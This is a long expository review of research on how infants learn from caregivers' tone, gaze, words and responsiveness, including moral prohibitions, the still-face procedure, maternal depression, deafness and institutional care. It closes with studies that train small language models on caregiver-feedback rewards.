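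Studies that compare which adult infants look at mostly favour the information view. Infants generally looked more at an unfamiliar experimenter than at their mothers, and in one study they did so even at home, where the mother should have been the expert. But the mother was often close by, and infants look at her less when they are near her, so they may have been getting comfort without looking. In another study, infants looked more at both adults when an unfamiliar experimenter presented a new toy, perhaps seeking information from one and reassurance from the other.

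Infants' behavior after looking at an adult gives little evidence about whether a parent's or a stranger's reaction influences them more. In some studies they explored a toy more after a stranger's reaction, and in others more after a parent's. Infants were rarely upset enough in any condition for the researchers to see whether a familiar person calmed them.

The few studies of threat favour the comfort view. Infants looked at adults more after a toy dog had barked than before. Ehli and colleagues also cite the visual cliff, where infants looked up more when facing a deep drop than a shallow one. I-LABS uses the same result to support the information view, because infants looked up only when they were unsure. A flat surface is neither frightening nor puzzling, so comparing it with a 30 cm drop can't separate the two explanations. A better test would also include a drop so deep that an infant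 was sure it was dangerous.

Adolph's experiments include some of those heights, but the mothers gave advice whether or not infants looked for it. The experiments therefore show that infants use advice as information, particularly when they are unsure, but not what a baby wants when it looks up. The same is true of Mumme and Fernald's study, in which an unfamiliar actress on video influenced which toy infants chose, although she could offer hardly any comfort.

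Ehli and colleagues suggest that both views may be right, with infants looking for information when a situation is puzzling and for comfort when it is frightening. When they wrote their review, nobody had tested this by varying familiarity and threat together. Even a baby who looks up for comfort sees the adult's face and can learn from it.

### What tone, gaze and words each add

Young infants mainly learn from the feeling in a caregiver's face or voice whether something is good or bad. The infants in Sorce's study held back almost as reliably when they saw an angry face as when they saw a fearful one, although anger and fear mean different things. Sullivan, Nimmapirat and Fiedler (2026), in *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface*, report that infants may not sort other people's negative expressions into specific emotions until they are 10 to 18 months old.

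A one-year-old might be sitting on a kitchen floor with four unfamiliar things within reach, including a mug of hot tea, when her father says "ah-ah!" sharply. She can tell from his tone that something is wrong, but without another clue, each object is equally likely to be the problem. If she sees him looking at the mug, the four possibilities shrink to one, which is 2 bits of information. She might get the same 2 bits from his timing if he spoke just as her hand reached the mug. Infants are sensitive to such timing, and Vaillant-Molina and Bahrick cite evidence that infants prefer people whose responses depend on the infants' own actions.

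A caregiver's tone and gaze don't show an infant why she should leave a mug of tea alone. The mug might be hot, breakable or the caregiver's own, and the reason determines whether she should also avoid a cold mug, a glass vase or her own cup. *Differing Roles of the Face and Voice in Early Human Communication* notes that the face mainly expresses feeling, while the voice can also form words that refer to things. When the child is old enough to understand "it's hot", she can apply the warning to the kettle and the oven door, and pick up the mug once the tea has cooled.

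The letting agent's feedback can be divided in the same way. A rating of 2 shows disapproval, as the sharp voice does, and pointing to the last line shows what the disapproval is about, as the gaze does. Only a stated reason, such as "so they can't miss it", would help the assistant with the clinic's letter.

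## How caregivers mark harm to others

A one-year-old who touches a hot mug learns from the pain why her father warned her, but biting her brother doesn't hurt her. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, argues that children therefore rely especially heavily on other people's reactions to learn that hitting or biting is wrong.

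Dahl compares three kinds of transgression:

- A moral transgression hurts someone else, for example by biting them.
- A prudential transgression puts the child at risk, such as climbing on the furniture.
- A pragmatic transgression causes inconvenience but no injury, such as spilling food.

By age three or four, children see harming others as a special case. They think it is wrong everywhere, even if people agree to allow it. Dahl asked whether caregivers' reactions a year or two earlier could help children learn this.

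There are two other reasons to expect caregivers to react strongly to harm. Mothers consider the rule against it very important, and it is hard to prevent children from breaking it. A gate can keep an infant off the stairs, but she can still bite anyone within reach.

### What mothers did at home

Dahl studied 26 families in the San Francisco Bay Area, each with an infant and an older sibling under eight. An observer filmed each family at home for 2.5 hours when the infant was 14 months old, and returned to most families at 19 and 24 months. Mothers stepped in about ten times an hour. Dahl analysed 1,861 of these situations: 120 were moral, 699 prudential and 1,042 pragmatic.

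In the table, a "direct command" is an order such as "Don't hit your brother", as opposed to a suggestion such as "Let's not hit each other". Softening means comforting the child, using a term of endearment or acknowledging what the child wants.

| Response | Moral | Prudential | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother physically intervened, share of situations | 31% | 31% | 21% |
| Physical interventions, share of all her interventions | 18% | 15% | 11% |
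| Direct commands, share of all commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother distracted the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother softened her response, child upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother softened her response, child not upset | 14% | 27% | 22% |
| Mother compromised or gave way | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
| Child protested in words | 3% | 5% | 7% |

Mothers were most insistent when their infants hurt someone, even though the possible injuries were less severe than when the infants put themselves in danger. On a scale where being hit by a car counted as 5 and being hit or bitten as 2, situations involving harm to others (moral) averaged 2.05, and those involving danger to the infant (prudential) averaged 2.94.

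Some of the differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Mothers were equally likely to use physical force at some point in moral and prudential situations, and only the share of their interventions that were physical differed. The differences between the two kinds of situation in giving way and in children's protests could be due to chance. Infants became upset in only about 13 of the moral situations, so the 8 per cent figure for softening represents roughly one case.

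Children complied more after hurting someone, even when their mothers did not physically hold them back. But a bite lasts only a moment, and an infant may find it easier to stop biting than to get down from a sofa she is enjoying, so her compliance does not show that she knows why biting is wrong.

### How the same "no" can differ

Infants can respond to an approving or prohibiting tone months before they understand the words. In *Mothers’ Orientations to Infants’ Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions*, Dahl (2014) summarises research on whether mothers' tone also depends on what the infant has done. The researchers analysed the sound of mothers' prohibitions, some spoken in everyday life and others prompted by an experiment.

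Mothers were most likely to sound stern about moral transgressions and fearful about prudential ones, and they tended to sound loving or playful about pragmatic ones. Mild anger was equally likely for all three.

If a mother says "no" in the same way to a spill and a bite, her infant learns that she objects to both but not that one is more serious. Differences in tone and insistence could supply that information. The infant can already tell the two acts apart because they look and feel different, so she only has to learn from her mother's voice which one matters more.

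Dahl's figures give a rough idea of how much one reaction could tell her. Suppose she has pulled the cat's tail for the first time, and thinks it equally likely that her mother will see this as a moral or a pragmatic transgression. Mothers used direct commands for 90 per cent of their commands in moral situations and 73 per cent in pragmatic ones. If her mother gives a direct command, the probability that she sees it as moral becomes

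0.90 / (0.90 + 0.73) ≈ 0.55

An infant therefore learns very little from one command. If she pulled the cat's tail ten times and got a direct command every time, the probability would rise to about 89 per cent, assuming each reaction was independent evidence. At the rate Dahl observed, mothers would respond to ten moral transgressions in about 15 hours. If the mother gave way, that would be stronger evidence that the act was minor, but mothers rarely did.

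A caregiver's lack of reaction can also be informative. In the research on tone, mothers responded to 85 per cent of moral transgressions, 62 per cent of prudential ones and 46 per cent of pragmatic ones.

A stern voice is still an unreliable guide to how serious an act is. Vrijders and colleagues point out that parents may speak sharply because they are under pressure, for example to get a child to school on time, or because they have already repeated a request several times. An infant who spills her porridge on a hurried morning might hear the voice her mother normally uses for biting. Many mothers told Dahl that aggressive conflicts with their infants often happened at stressful times, so some of the sternness after a bite may come from the stress.

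Ratings can also fail to separate inconvenience from harm. The letting agent might give the same 2 out of 5 to a letter with untidy formatting, which is inconvenient, and to one that hides the rent rise, which could harm the tenant. The assistant, like the child who bites, does not suffer that harm itself. If the agent reacted much more strongly to hidden rises than to untidy formatting, the assistant could at least learn which fault was worse.

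### Whether these signals teach right and wrong

The home observations show that children's behaviour varies with their mothers' signals, but not that the signals cause children to form moral concepts. To test this, researchers could follow many families and see whether children distinguish moral rules from other rules earlier when their parents' reactions to the two differ more. Dahl's sample was too small for such a comparison.

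An experiment by Dahl comes closer to testing cause and effect, though only for obedience. It varied the tone of voice used to stop infants from approaching an unfamiliar object. In preliminary data, 24-month-olds complied more readily when the prohibition was in the tone mothers use for moral transgressions than when it was in the tone they use for pragmatic ones. This suggests that tone itself can affect behaviour, but a child might obey a stern voice without forming any idea of harm.

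In Dahl's account, moral rules differ from other rules because breaking them harms another person, and mothers insist on them more for that reason. This insistence may help by drawing the infant's attention to the harm. An infant who learned only that biting is very serious would still not know what biting has in common with pushing or scratching.

Strong early reactions may not be necessary either. Most of the parents in the home study had college degrees, and caregivers in other communities behave differently. Dahl cites observations of Inuit families who rarely corrected very young children explicitly, and of low-income mothers who encouraged toddlers to hit back but not to start fights. Yet people in very different communities distinguish moral rules from other rules. If children in families that rarely correct them also learn the distinction, they must learn it partly in other ways.

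### The victim's reaction

An infant may learn more about harm from the victim than from the caregiver. A brother who has just been bitten cries straight away, and the infant can connect his crying with how it feels when someone hurts her. Dahl argues that a child needs social signals to learn about harm, and the brother's crying is as much a social signal as a mother's voice.

Dahl describes an experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues that separated the effect of harm from that of prohibition. Preschoolers saw an unfamiliar action either hurt a puppet or make a box produce a sound, and in both cases an adult prohibited it. The children who saw the puppet in pain treated the action as a moral transgression. The others treated it as a breach of convention or as no transgression, so the prohibition alone was not enough to make them see the action as a moral transgression. These children were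 older than the infants in the home study, so the result does not show what a one-year-old would conclude.

Infants may also be able to infer harm without seeing anyone in distress. In *Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions*, Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt (2023) showed 72 infants aged 18 months a film of an actor tearing up a picture with a tool. All the infants saw the same images, but the conversation they heard beforehand differed. One group heard a second person ask the actor not to destroy the picture because it would make her sad. Another group heard her ask the actor to use a different tool, and a third heard her ask for the tool the actor then used.

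Eight of the 24 infants in the first group showed signs of concern, compared with none in the second and one in the third. Infants' pupils, which widen with emotional arousal, also widened more in the first group than in the second. The woman did not cry, and nobody scolded the actor.

The researchers want the result repeated with larger samples. The result doesn't rule out caregivers' influence, because an 18-month-old has already experienced many reactions to hitting and biting. The first group heard both a complete ban and a mention of sadness, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

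### Early preferences and imitation

Some psychologists think infants prefer helpful behaviour before they have had much chance to learn about it. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-old babies two films side by side. In one, a ball seemed to be trying to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it up. In the other, the second ball pushed it down. The babies looked at the helping film for an average of 45.6 seconds and the hindering film for 30.1 seconds. They showed no clear preference overall when the first ball did not move by itself and so did not seem to be trying to climb.

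A second group of 18 newborns also looked longer at helping. But babies may look longer at something without judging it to be good, and Geraci and colleagues say it is still unclear whether infants' earliest responses are moral or only social.

Evidence from older infants is less favourable. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that 37 laboratories tested the well-known finding that infants prefer a character who helps another up a hill. The analysis included 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Among those who saw one character help or hinder another, 49 per cent preferred the helper, which is no better than chance. Among the others, who saw characters push an inanimate object up or down, 56 per cent preferred the one pushing up, which was not reliably different from chance either. These results make it harder to argue that a strong preference for helpers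 is already in place when infants begin to hit and bite, though they don't directly contradict the newborn study, which measured looking time rather than choices.

Even an infant who prefers helpful characters may not mind hurting people herself. Of the 22 infants who took part in all three of Dahl's home visits, 18 hurt someone on purpose at least once without being visibly provoked or distressed. One mother in an earlier interview study said her 18-month-old would get excited while playing and give her parents "a big whack in our face". Dahl suggests that infants who do this may be playing or exploring what happens when they hit someone. This behaviour is hard to explain if infants already dislike unprovoked harm and hit only in revenge.

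Infants can also learn rules by watching other people. Schmidt and colleagues had an adult show 18-month-olds a simple game-like action, presenting it either as how "we" do it or as a personal preference. When a puppet later did something different, the infants corrected it more often if the adult had presented the action as how "we" do it. They learned the rule and tried to enforce it without being scolded for breaking it. But breaking this rule hurts no one, so this kind of imitation could teach a child what people do without teaching her what makes harm different.

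These sources probably work together. The victim's reaction is the most relevant to moral concepts, because it concerns what makes an act harmful. A mother's sternness could draw an infant's attention to that reaction, particularly when she is enjoying herself and hasn't noticed that her brother is crying.

### Explaining harm and asserting power

A caregiver can also put the harm into words. Mothers in the home study explained their objections in 41 per cent of situations, about equally often for all three kinds of transgression. When they explained an objection to a moral transgression, they mentioned harm to someone else 63 per cent of the time, as in "That'll hurt your sister". When they explained an objection to a pragmatic transgression, they did so only 1 per cent of the time.

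For a child who understands it, such a remark is much more informative than a direct command. If she again thinks her mother is equally likely to see pulling the cat's tail as a moral or a pragmatic issue, hearing about harm to the cat raises the probability that it is a moral one to about 98 per cent. She also learns what the problem is. But according to research that Dahl cites, infants early in their second year understand only 30 to 40 per cent of simple requests for objects, so many may not follow the explanation.

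The alternative is power assertion, in which a parent relies on force, criticism and forceful commands, with little sensitivity or explanation. Some mothers used it more than others, but Chen's analysis of the same home observations found that both groups became more assertive when their infants hurt someone. A mother can also combine force with explanation, such as by holding back a child's arm while telling the child that hitting hurts.

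This makes it hard to tell from the observations which works better. Mothers gave explanations in 67 per cent of situations where children protested and 40 per cent of those where they didn't. Explanations may have encouraged children to argue, but mothers may also have explained because the children were already arguing. A fair test would keep the tone and the command the same, add an explanation for only some of the children, and later compare how the two groups responded to a new way of hurting someone.

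The experiments indirectly support explaining to children how an action harms others. Preschoolers in Srinivasan's experiment interpreted the same prohibition differently when they could see that the action caused pain, and infants in Kassecker's showed more concern after hearing that the action would make someone sad. Neither experiment compared parents who explain with parents who rely on force, but both suggest that information about the victim tells children something a prohibition alone does not.

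An explanation is probably most useful when the child can't see the harm. A child who bites his brother sees him cry at once, but a friend he lies to may not find out until the next day, when the child is somewhere else. The harm from a hidden rent rise is also delayed and out of sight.

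## What children lose when signals are weak or missing

Feedback can fail to reach a child in several ways. A caregiver may stop reacting, react at the wrong moments or speak in a flat voice. The child may be unable to see or hear the reaction, or may have no regular caregiver. Researchers can't withhold feedback from babies for months, so they rely on experiments that last minutes or hours, comparisons between children in different circumstances, and one randomised trial of foster care. These studies mostly measured speech, attention or general ability, and did not test whether children learned that hurting people is wrong.

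### A caregiver who stops reacting

In 1978, Edward Tronick and colleagues described the still-face procedure. A mother plays face to face with her baby as usual, then suddenly stops. For about two minutes she looks at the baby with a blank expression and doesn't speak, gesture or touch. Then she starts playing again.

According to *Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face*, babies typically look away, smile less, become increasingly distressed and start to cry when an adult keeps a still face. Researchers have used the still-face procedure in more than 80 studies, and the effect hardly depends on the infants' sex or on how long each stage lasts.

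Babies also try to get their mothers to respond. *Pre-linguistic infants employ complex communicative loops to engage mothers in social exchanges* reports that infants as young as three months vocalised more while their mothers kept still. This suggests that they already expect people to react to what they do.

Babies recover only partly, at least in the first few minutes. When the mother starts playing again, they answer her voice more than before, but they are still less cheerful and more upset than they were at the start. The procedure doesn't test whether they learn less well.

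*Infant Responses to Maternal Still Face at 9 Months Predict Social Abilities* (Yato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2010) followed 231 Japanese children and found that their reactions to the still face at nine months predicted their social abilities at 18 months. The reactions may reflect a baby's temperament or earlier care, but two minutes of a blank face can't have caused the later differences in social ability. Care is a plausible explanation because infants with more sensitive mothers show more positive feeling during the still face.

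The mother also withdraws her voice, touch, changing expression and replies all at once, so the procedure can't show which of them the baby misses. Her steady gaze contradicts her lack of response, because it usually means that she is ready to play. The mothers' frozen faces in the visual cliff experiments may have upset babies for the same reason.

### The same smiles at the wrong moments

A response is contingent when its timing and content depend on what the learner has just done. Researchers can study contingency separately by giving two groups of babies the same responses and changing only the timing. Goldstein, King and West (2003) did this in *Social Interaction Shapes Babbling*, with 30 infants about eight months old and their mothers.

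Each mother and baby first played for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, half the mothers smiled, moved closer and touched their babies, without speaking, as soon as the babies made a sound. The other mothers followed instructions over headphones to do the same things, usually when the baby had not just made a sound.

Science News' *Babble Rousers* reports that well-timed responses made infants' babbling more mature almost at once. The infants produced more syllables such as "da" and "gu", breathed more deeply as they vocalised, and lost the nasal tone that many had at the start. Their babbling remained more mature than the other infants' during the final ten minutes, when all the mothers played freely. Nobody retested them days later, so the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

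The babies can't have been copying their mothers, who were silent. The mothers also responded to any sound, so they weren't rewarding only the better syllables. Perhaps the babies put more effort into using their voices once they found that this brought their mothers closer. Badly timed smiles may also have discouraged the other babies, but that can't explain why the babies who got well-timed responses babbled better than they had before.

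Timing also affects what babies learn from speech. In *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), Goldstein and Schwade had mothers of 9.5-month-olds speak either just after their babies babbled or at unrelated times. Infants who heard well-timed speech quickly began to use its sound patterns in their own babbling, and the others did not.

### Live teachers, recordings and video calls

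Recordings can offer a child excellent speech, but the speaker can't respond. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, tested whether babies can learn from recordings. Between 6 and 12 months, infants become much worse at hearing differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. The researchers tried to reverse this in nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes.

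Over four weeks, one group of infants had twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. A control group had similar sessions in English. The researchers then taught the infants to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed, and tested them with two similar Mandarin consonants.

The Mandarin group scored 65.7 per cent and the English group 56.7, where guessing would give 50. The Mandarin group did about as well as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants tested up to 12 days after their last session did no worse than those tested sooner.

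Two more groups had the same number of sessions with recordings of the same Mandarin speakers, either on video or as sound alone. They did no better than the infants who had heard only English, even though the recordings contained about 50 per cent more Mandarin than the live sessions, with an average of 49,866 syllables compared with 33,120.

The infants also paid less attention to the recordings. On a five-point scale, their attention averaged 3.5 for the live Mandarin speakers, 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for the sound recording. Inattention may not be the whole explanation, because the video group paid more attention than the sound-only group without learning more. The live speakers also made eye contact, used the infants' names and often looked at the toys they were talking about while the infants followed their gaze. Any of these could have helped the infants learn. The study was small,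 with only 10 to 15 infants in each group finishing it.

Video calls let researchers separate a teacher's responsiveness from physical presence. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff taught new verbs to 36 two-year-olds. Some learned from a person in the room, some over a video call, and some from a recording of that person teaching another child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the experimenter performing an unfamiliar turning action while saying "I'm meeping this toy". The children later saw two film clips side by side and heard "Where is meeping?"

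Children learned the verbs from the live teacher and the video call, but not from the recording, according to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013). The recorded teacher was responding to a different child, so her pauses and replies came at the wrong times for the child watching.

*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result with 176 toddlers. A speaker put one new toy in an opaque bucket and another in a clear container, then looked into the bucket and said, "I see a modi!" To learn the word, children had to follow her gaze to a toy they couldn't see. A responsive speaker used the child's name and waited if the child got distracted, while an unresponsive one kept to a script. The table shows how many times out of four children then picked the right toy. Guessing gives an average of 2.

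| Speaker | Aged 24 months | Aged 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On video, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The younger children did reliably better than guessing only with a responsive speaker in the room. The older ones also learned from an unresponsive speaker in the room, so they seem to have depended less on the speaker's responses. Neither group reliably learned from video. But the differences between the younger children's four scores could be due to chance, so the evidence that they needed a responsive speaker is weak.

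Troseth and colleagues suggest several reasons why Roseberry's toddlers may have done better on video. They had a playful warm-up with the person on the screen, heard each new verb 12 times and took the test on a screen. Troseth's toddlers had no warm-up on video, heard the word four times and had to apply it to real toys. They also took part before video calls were common, and may not have realised that a person on television could be talking to them.

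### A flat voice

A mother may answer her baby and still convey little feeling. Depressed mothers speak to their infants in a less exaggerated way than other mothers do. In *Infants of Depressed Mothers, Although Competent Learners, Fail to Learn in Response*, Kaplan and colleagues tested how this affects learning. They played each infant a short recording of the infant's own mother talking to them, then showed a picture of a face, and tested whether the infant learned to connect the two.

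Infants of mothers who weren't depressed learned the connection easily, but infants of depressed mothers did not. These infants learned well when they heard an unfamiliar mother who wasn't depressed, but their own mothers' speech didn't help them learn.

As infants get older, the difficulty can spread to speakers other than their own mother. Infants aged 6 to 13 months whose mothers had been depressed for a long time failed to learn even from the lively speech of an unfamiliar mother. But they learned unusually well from men's speech, so a different kind of voice could still help.

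Lam-Cassettari and Kohlhoff (2020), in *Effect of maternal depression on infant-directed speech to prelinguistic infants*, recorded 13 mothers with symptoms of depression and 13 without as they played with their six-month-olds. The mothers with symptoms spoke in a lower, flatter pitch, and listeners heard less positive feeling in their speech. They also spoke less and took longer to reply. *Infant-Directed Speech to 3-Month-Old Severe Preterm Infants* reports that most studies find that depressed mothers talk less, but a few find no difference. An infant with a depressed mother may therefore get less feedback in everyday life, with flatter pitch and longer delays.

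Kaplan's recordings removed the differences in timing during the test, but not the infants' months of earlier experience. A follow-up experiment again found weaker learning in infants of depressed mothers, though demographic differences between the families explained part of the gap. Ratings of how sensitively a mother played with her infant predicted how well the infant learned, but the amount of pitch variation in her speech did not.

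High pitch may matter less than the feeling that usually comes with it. *Motherese in Interaction*, a review of research on baby talk, reports that six-month-olds do not prefer baby talk to adult speech when both sound equally happy, and that they prefer adult speech when it sounds happier. A depressed mother who raised her pitch without sounding warmer might therefore not hold her baby's attention any better.

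Some studies have found differences that last beyond a single session. In *Association of Postpartum Maternal Mood With Infant Speech Perception*, infants whose mothers were in a lower mood two months after the birth developed brain responses to changes in a syllable's pitch more slowly, up to the age of 6.5 months. This was true even when the low mood was too mild to count as clinical depression. *Maternal Depression Affects Infants’ Lexical Processing Abilities in the Second Year* found that mothers' depression, but not their anxiety, predicted how well infants processed words, even after the researchers controlled for vocabulary size. Both findings are correlations, so inherited differences or family stress may account for some of the effect.

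Children probably depend less on an exaggerated tone as their language improves. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes an experiment in which 21-month-olds, as a group, learned new words only from baby talk. Those with larger vocabularies also learned from ordinary speech, and so did 27-month-olds. The experiment wasn't about depression, but it suggests that a flat voice is a bigger obstacle for a child who knows few words.

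### When a child cannot see a face clearly

A child with poor sight may miss a parent's expression and gaze even if the parent responds warmly and on time. In *Gaze Orienting in the Social World*, Grumi, Capelli and colleagues (2024) studied whether voice and touch, which might substitute for these visual cues, guide attention in the same way for infants with and without visual impairment.

The researchers filmed 24 infants with low vision and 21 sighted infants, all about 11 months old, during two minutes of play and two minutes of still face. None of the infants was blind. Mothers in the two groups used voice and touch to similar extents, but during play the sighted infants spent more time looking at their mothers and less time looking at objects than the infants with low vision did.

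The same behaviour by mothers was also linked to different responses from infants in the two groups. Sighted infants whose mothers sang or spoke affectionately more often looked at them more. In the other group, more singing and affectionate talk was linked to more unfocused gaze. Practical touch, such as supporting an infant's body or tapping to get attention, was linked to more looking at objects and less looking at the mother. No kind of voice or touch was linked to more looking at the mother in this group.

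This evidence suggests that a parent can't replace a smile simply by singing more. But gaze is a poor measure of attention in a child who sees badly, because an infant who stares at nothing while her mother sings may be listening closely. The researchers call their findings mainly exploratory, and correlations can't show whether touch directed the infants' attention or mothers touched infants who were already busy with a toy.

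Poor sight can reduce other signals too. In earlier research that Grumi and colleagues cite, mothers talked less to 18-month-olds with little or no vision, and named and described things for them less often. Children who can't see what a parent is looking at may give fewer signs of interest, so the parent has less to respond to. Part of what these children lose may therefore be responsive conversation, which parents can restore by learning to recognise other signs of interest, such as a pause or a hand movement.

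During the COVID-19 pandemic, masks hid part of the faces many children saw. Carnevali, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Face Processing in Early Development*, reviewed 129 studies to assess how this might harm children's development. Infants use the mouth particularly when learning speech, and they learn to read feelings from the whole face. The effect on development was still unknown when the review appeared. It was probably limited for young babies, since the face they see most often is their main caregiver's, and that person rarely wears a mask at home.

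### Late access to language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language when the child is born. A deaf child who has neither sign language nor speech they can follow still sees smiles, frowns, gestures and gaze, but misses conversation, including explanations of what other people think and feel.

Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with a false-belief task. A child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Hearing children usually start answering correctly at around four or five. Deaf children whose deaf parents sign to them from birth do so at about the same age, but deaf children of hearing parents often do so years later.

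Deaf children who learn to sign early don't have this delay, so deafness can't be its cause. Seeing people's faces isn't enough to prevent it. The delay matters for understanding harms such as lying, where a child has to recognize that the victim believes something false.

Some recovery is possible even in adulthood. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf people in Nicaragua, where pupils at new schools for the deaf had created their own sign language. The first pupils had learned an early form with few signs for thinking and knowing, and as adults they did worse on false-belief tasks than younger signers. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better on the tasks. They had also spent more time with other signers, so the new vocabulary may not have been the only cause.

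### Growing up without a regular caregiver

A child in an institution may lose every kind of signal at once. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, a randomised trial led by Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah, studied whether a foster family can restore what is missing. It began with 136 children aged 6 to 31 months in Romanian institutions, where staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children. The researchers randomly assigned half of the children to foster families, whom the project trained and supported, while the other half remained in the ordinary care system.

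At four and a half, the foster group averaged an IQ of 81 and the other group 73. Local children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109, so foster care closed only about a fifth of the gap. Children who moved to a family before age two generally gained more than those who moved later. At 18, the foster group was still about nine IQ points ahead.

Recovery also varied by disorder. At age four and a half, anxiety and depression were about half as common in the foster group, but attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was no less common.

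Because children were chosen at random for foster care, the difference between the two groups is good evidence that family care helped. That difference may understate the benefit, since many children in the comparison group later left the institutions. The gap between the foster group and children who had always lived with families is harder to interpret. Children whose parents give them up may differ from others in health or prenatal care, so early deprivation may not explain the whole gap.

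The trial also can't show which part of family life helped the children. A foster parent talks, plays, comforts and responds, and is the same person every day. The results fit the idea that infants need responsive feedback, but they would look much the same if these children mainly needed a secure attachment or more to do.

### What other channels can make up for

Another channel can replace a missing one if it conveys the same thing and the child can use it. Sign language is the clearest example, because it can do everything speech does for a child's understanding of other minds. It can also convey warmth. *Motherese in Interaction* reports that deaf infants pay more attention to the exaggerated signing adults use with babies than to ordinary signing, and respond to it with more feeling.

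Touch can make up for less, because it is much harder to tell what a touch refers to, but it can still help a baby pay attention. Four-month-olds usually take little interest in a face that looks away from them. In an experiment that Grumi and colleagues describe, babies of this age learned to recognise such a face only when a parent gently stroked them.

Touch also helped some infants during a still face. When mothers kept a blank expression but continued to touch their infants, infants of depressed mothers smiled more and watched their mothers' hands, while other infants still tended to grimace, cry and look away. Infants used to an unexpressive face may have learned to rely more on touch. Their smiles may not mean they were comfortable, though, because *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm* suggests that infants of depressed mothers may use positive expressions to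 control their own distress.

When one person's signals are weak or missing, another person can sometimes help a child learn. An unfamiliar mother's voice helped the infants of depressed mothers learn, as did a man's voice for older infants. Troseth and colleagues cite two studies in which toddlers were more likely to learn words from a video call if an adult sat beside them and showed them how to respond to the person on the screen.

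Adding a channel doesn't make up for poor timing. Kuhl's video group could see the speaker's face and hear plenty of speech but learned nothing measurable. Goldstein's mothers combined smiles, closeness and touch, which had little effect when the timing was wrong. Children need someone to respond to what they are doing, whichever channel that person uses. Toddlers can manage some tasks without this, as Troseth's 30-month-olds did, but those children had already had two and a half years of people responding to them.

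Smiles, tone and touch also can't replace language when a child needs to learn what someone else believes. A boy can tell from them that his friend is upset, but he needs words or signs to learn that she is upset because she believed what he told her. Learning a language later can repair some of this loss, just as a foster family can repair some of the harm of living in an institution. But the Romanian children who waited longest for a family generally recovered least.

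## Caregiver feedback tested on small language models

A mother who doesn't understand her two-year-old may say "Hm?", look puzzled and repeat part of what the child said. Researchers can't separate these signals in a child's everyday life, but they can train several copies of a language model, each on a different signal, and compare the results. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi did this for grammar in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026).

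### What a "Hm?" can teach

Children mostly learn which sentences are possible by hearing them. They get much less negative evidence, meaning information that a sentence is wrong. A child who never hears "Need some milk" can't tell whether it is a mistake or something nobody has said yet. Brown and Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents rarely correct grammar outright, so psychologists have looked for less direct signals.

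*Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback* (Fourtassi, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" from the caregiver, and then says "I need some milk". The "Hm?" is a clarification request. It doesn't show which word is missing, or even that grammar was the problem, since the caregiver may not have heard.

*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi, 2023) found, in a large set of transcribed conversations, that caregivers were more likely to ask for clarification after an ungrammatical utterance and more likely to acknowledge a grammatical one. Children's utterances also became more grammatical immediately after a clarification request.

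Saxton, Houston-Price and Dawson (2005), in *The prompt hypothesis*, tested this with 45 children aged two and four. Every 60 seconds, an adult asked two clarification questions in a row. Children changed wrong forms into right ones more often than the reverse, across ten kinds of grammatical structure. The researchers think such questions prompt children to recall forms they have already learned, so the experiment doesn't show that clarification questions can teach new grammar.

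### RLHF with caregivers as the raters

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026) tested whether a learner could improve its grammar using caregivers' clarification requests alone. They adapted RLHF by replacing raters' judgements with caregivers' natural reactions. They trained a reward model to predict which utterances would prompt a clarification request, then gave a small language model more reward for sentences that were unlikely to prompt one. This model produced more grammatical sentences than one trained only on speech to children.

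Liu and colleagues extended the method to four kinds of caregiver response:

- Communicative feedback shows whether the caregiver understood. It includes acknowledgements, such as "okay", and clarification requests, such as "huh?"
- Structural alignment is the caregiver's reuse of the child's sentence pattern. If the child says "I eat", the caregiver might say "Mommy eats too".
- Semantic contingency is how closely the reply follows the child's meaning. If the child says "big dog", "Yes, that dog is huge" has high contingency and "Put your shoes on" has low contingency.
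- Affective feedback is the warmth of the reply, as in "that's amazing!" compared with a neutral remark.

The learner was a version of the early language model GPT-2 with only two layers and a vocabulary of at most 5,000 words. The researchers first trained it on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregivers' speech to children from CHILDES, a large database of transcribed conversations.

Software then scored the caregivers' replies in CHILDES for each signal. For structural alignment, it labelled every word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, and listed the pairs of neighbouring labels in the child's utterance and in the reply. The score was

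alignment = number of pairs in both lists / number of pairs in the longer list

Suppose a mother replies to her child with "He is a lion", which contains the pairs pronoun–verb, verb–article and article–noun. If the child said the same thing, all three pairs match and the score is 1. If the child said "He a lion", only article–noun matches and the score is 1/3. Semantic contingency would be high in both cases, because her reply is close to the child's meaning.

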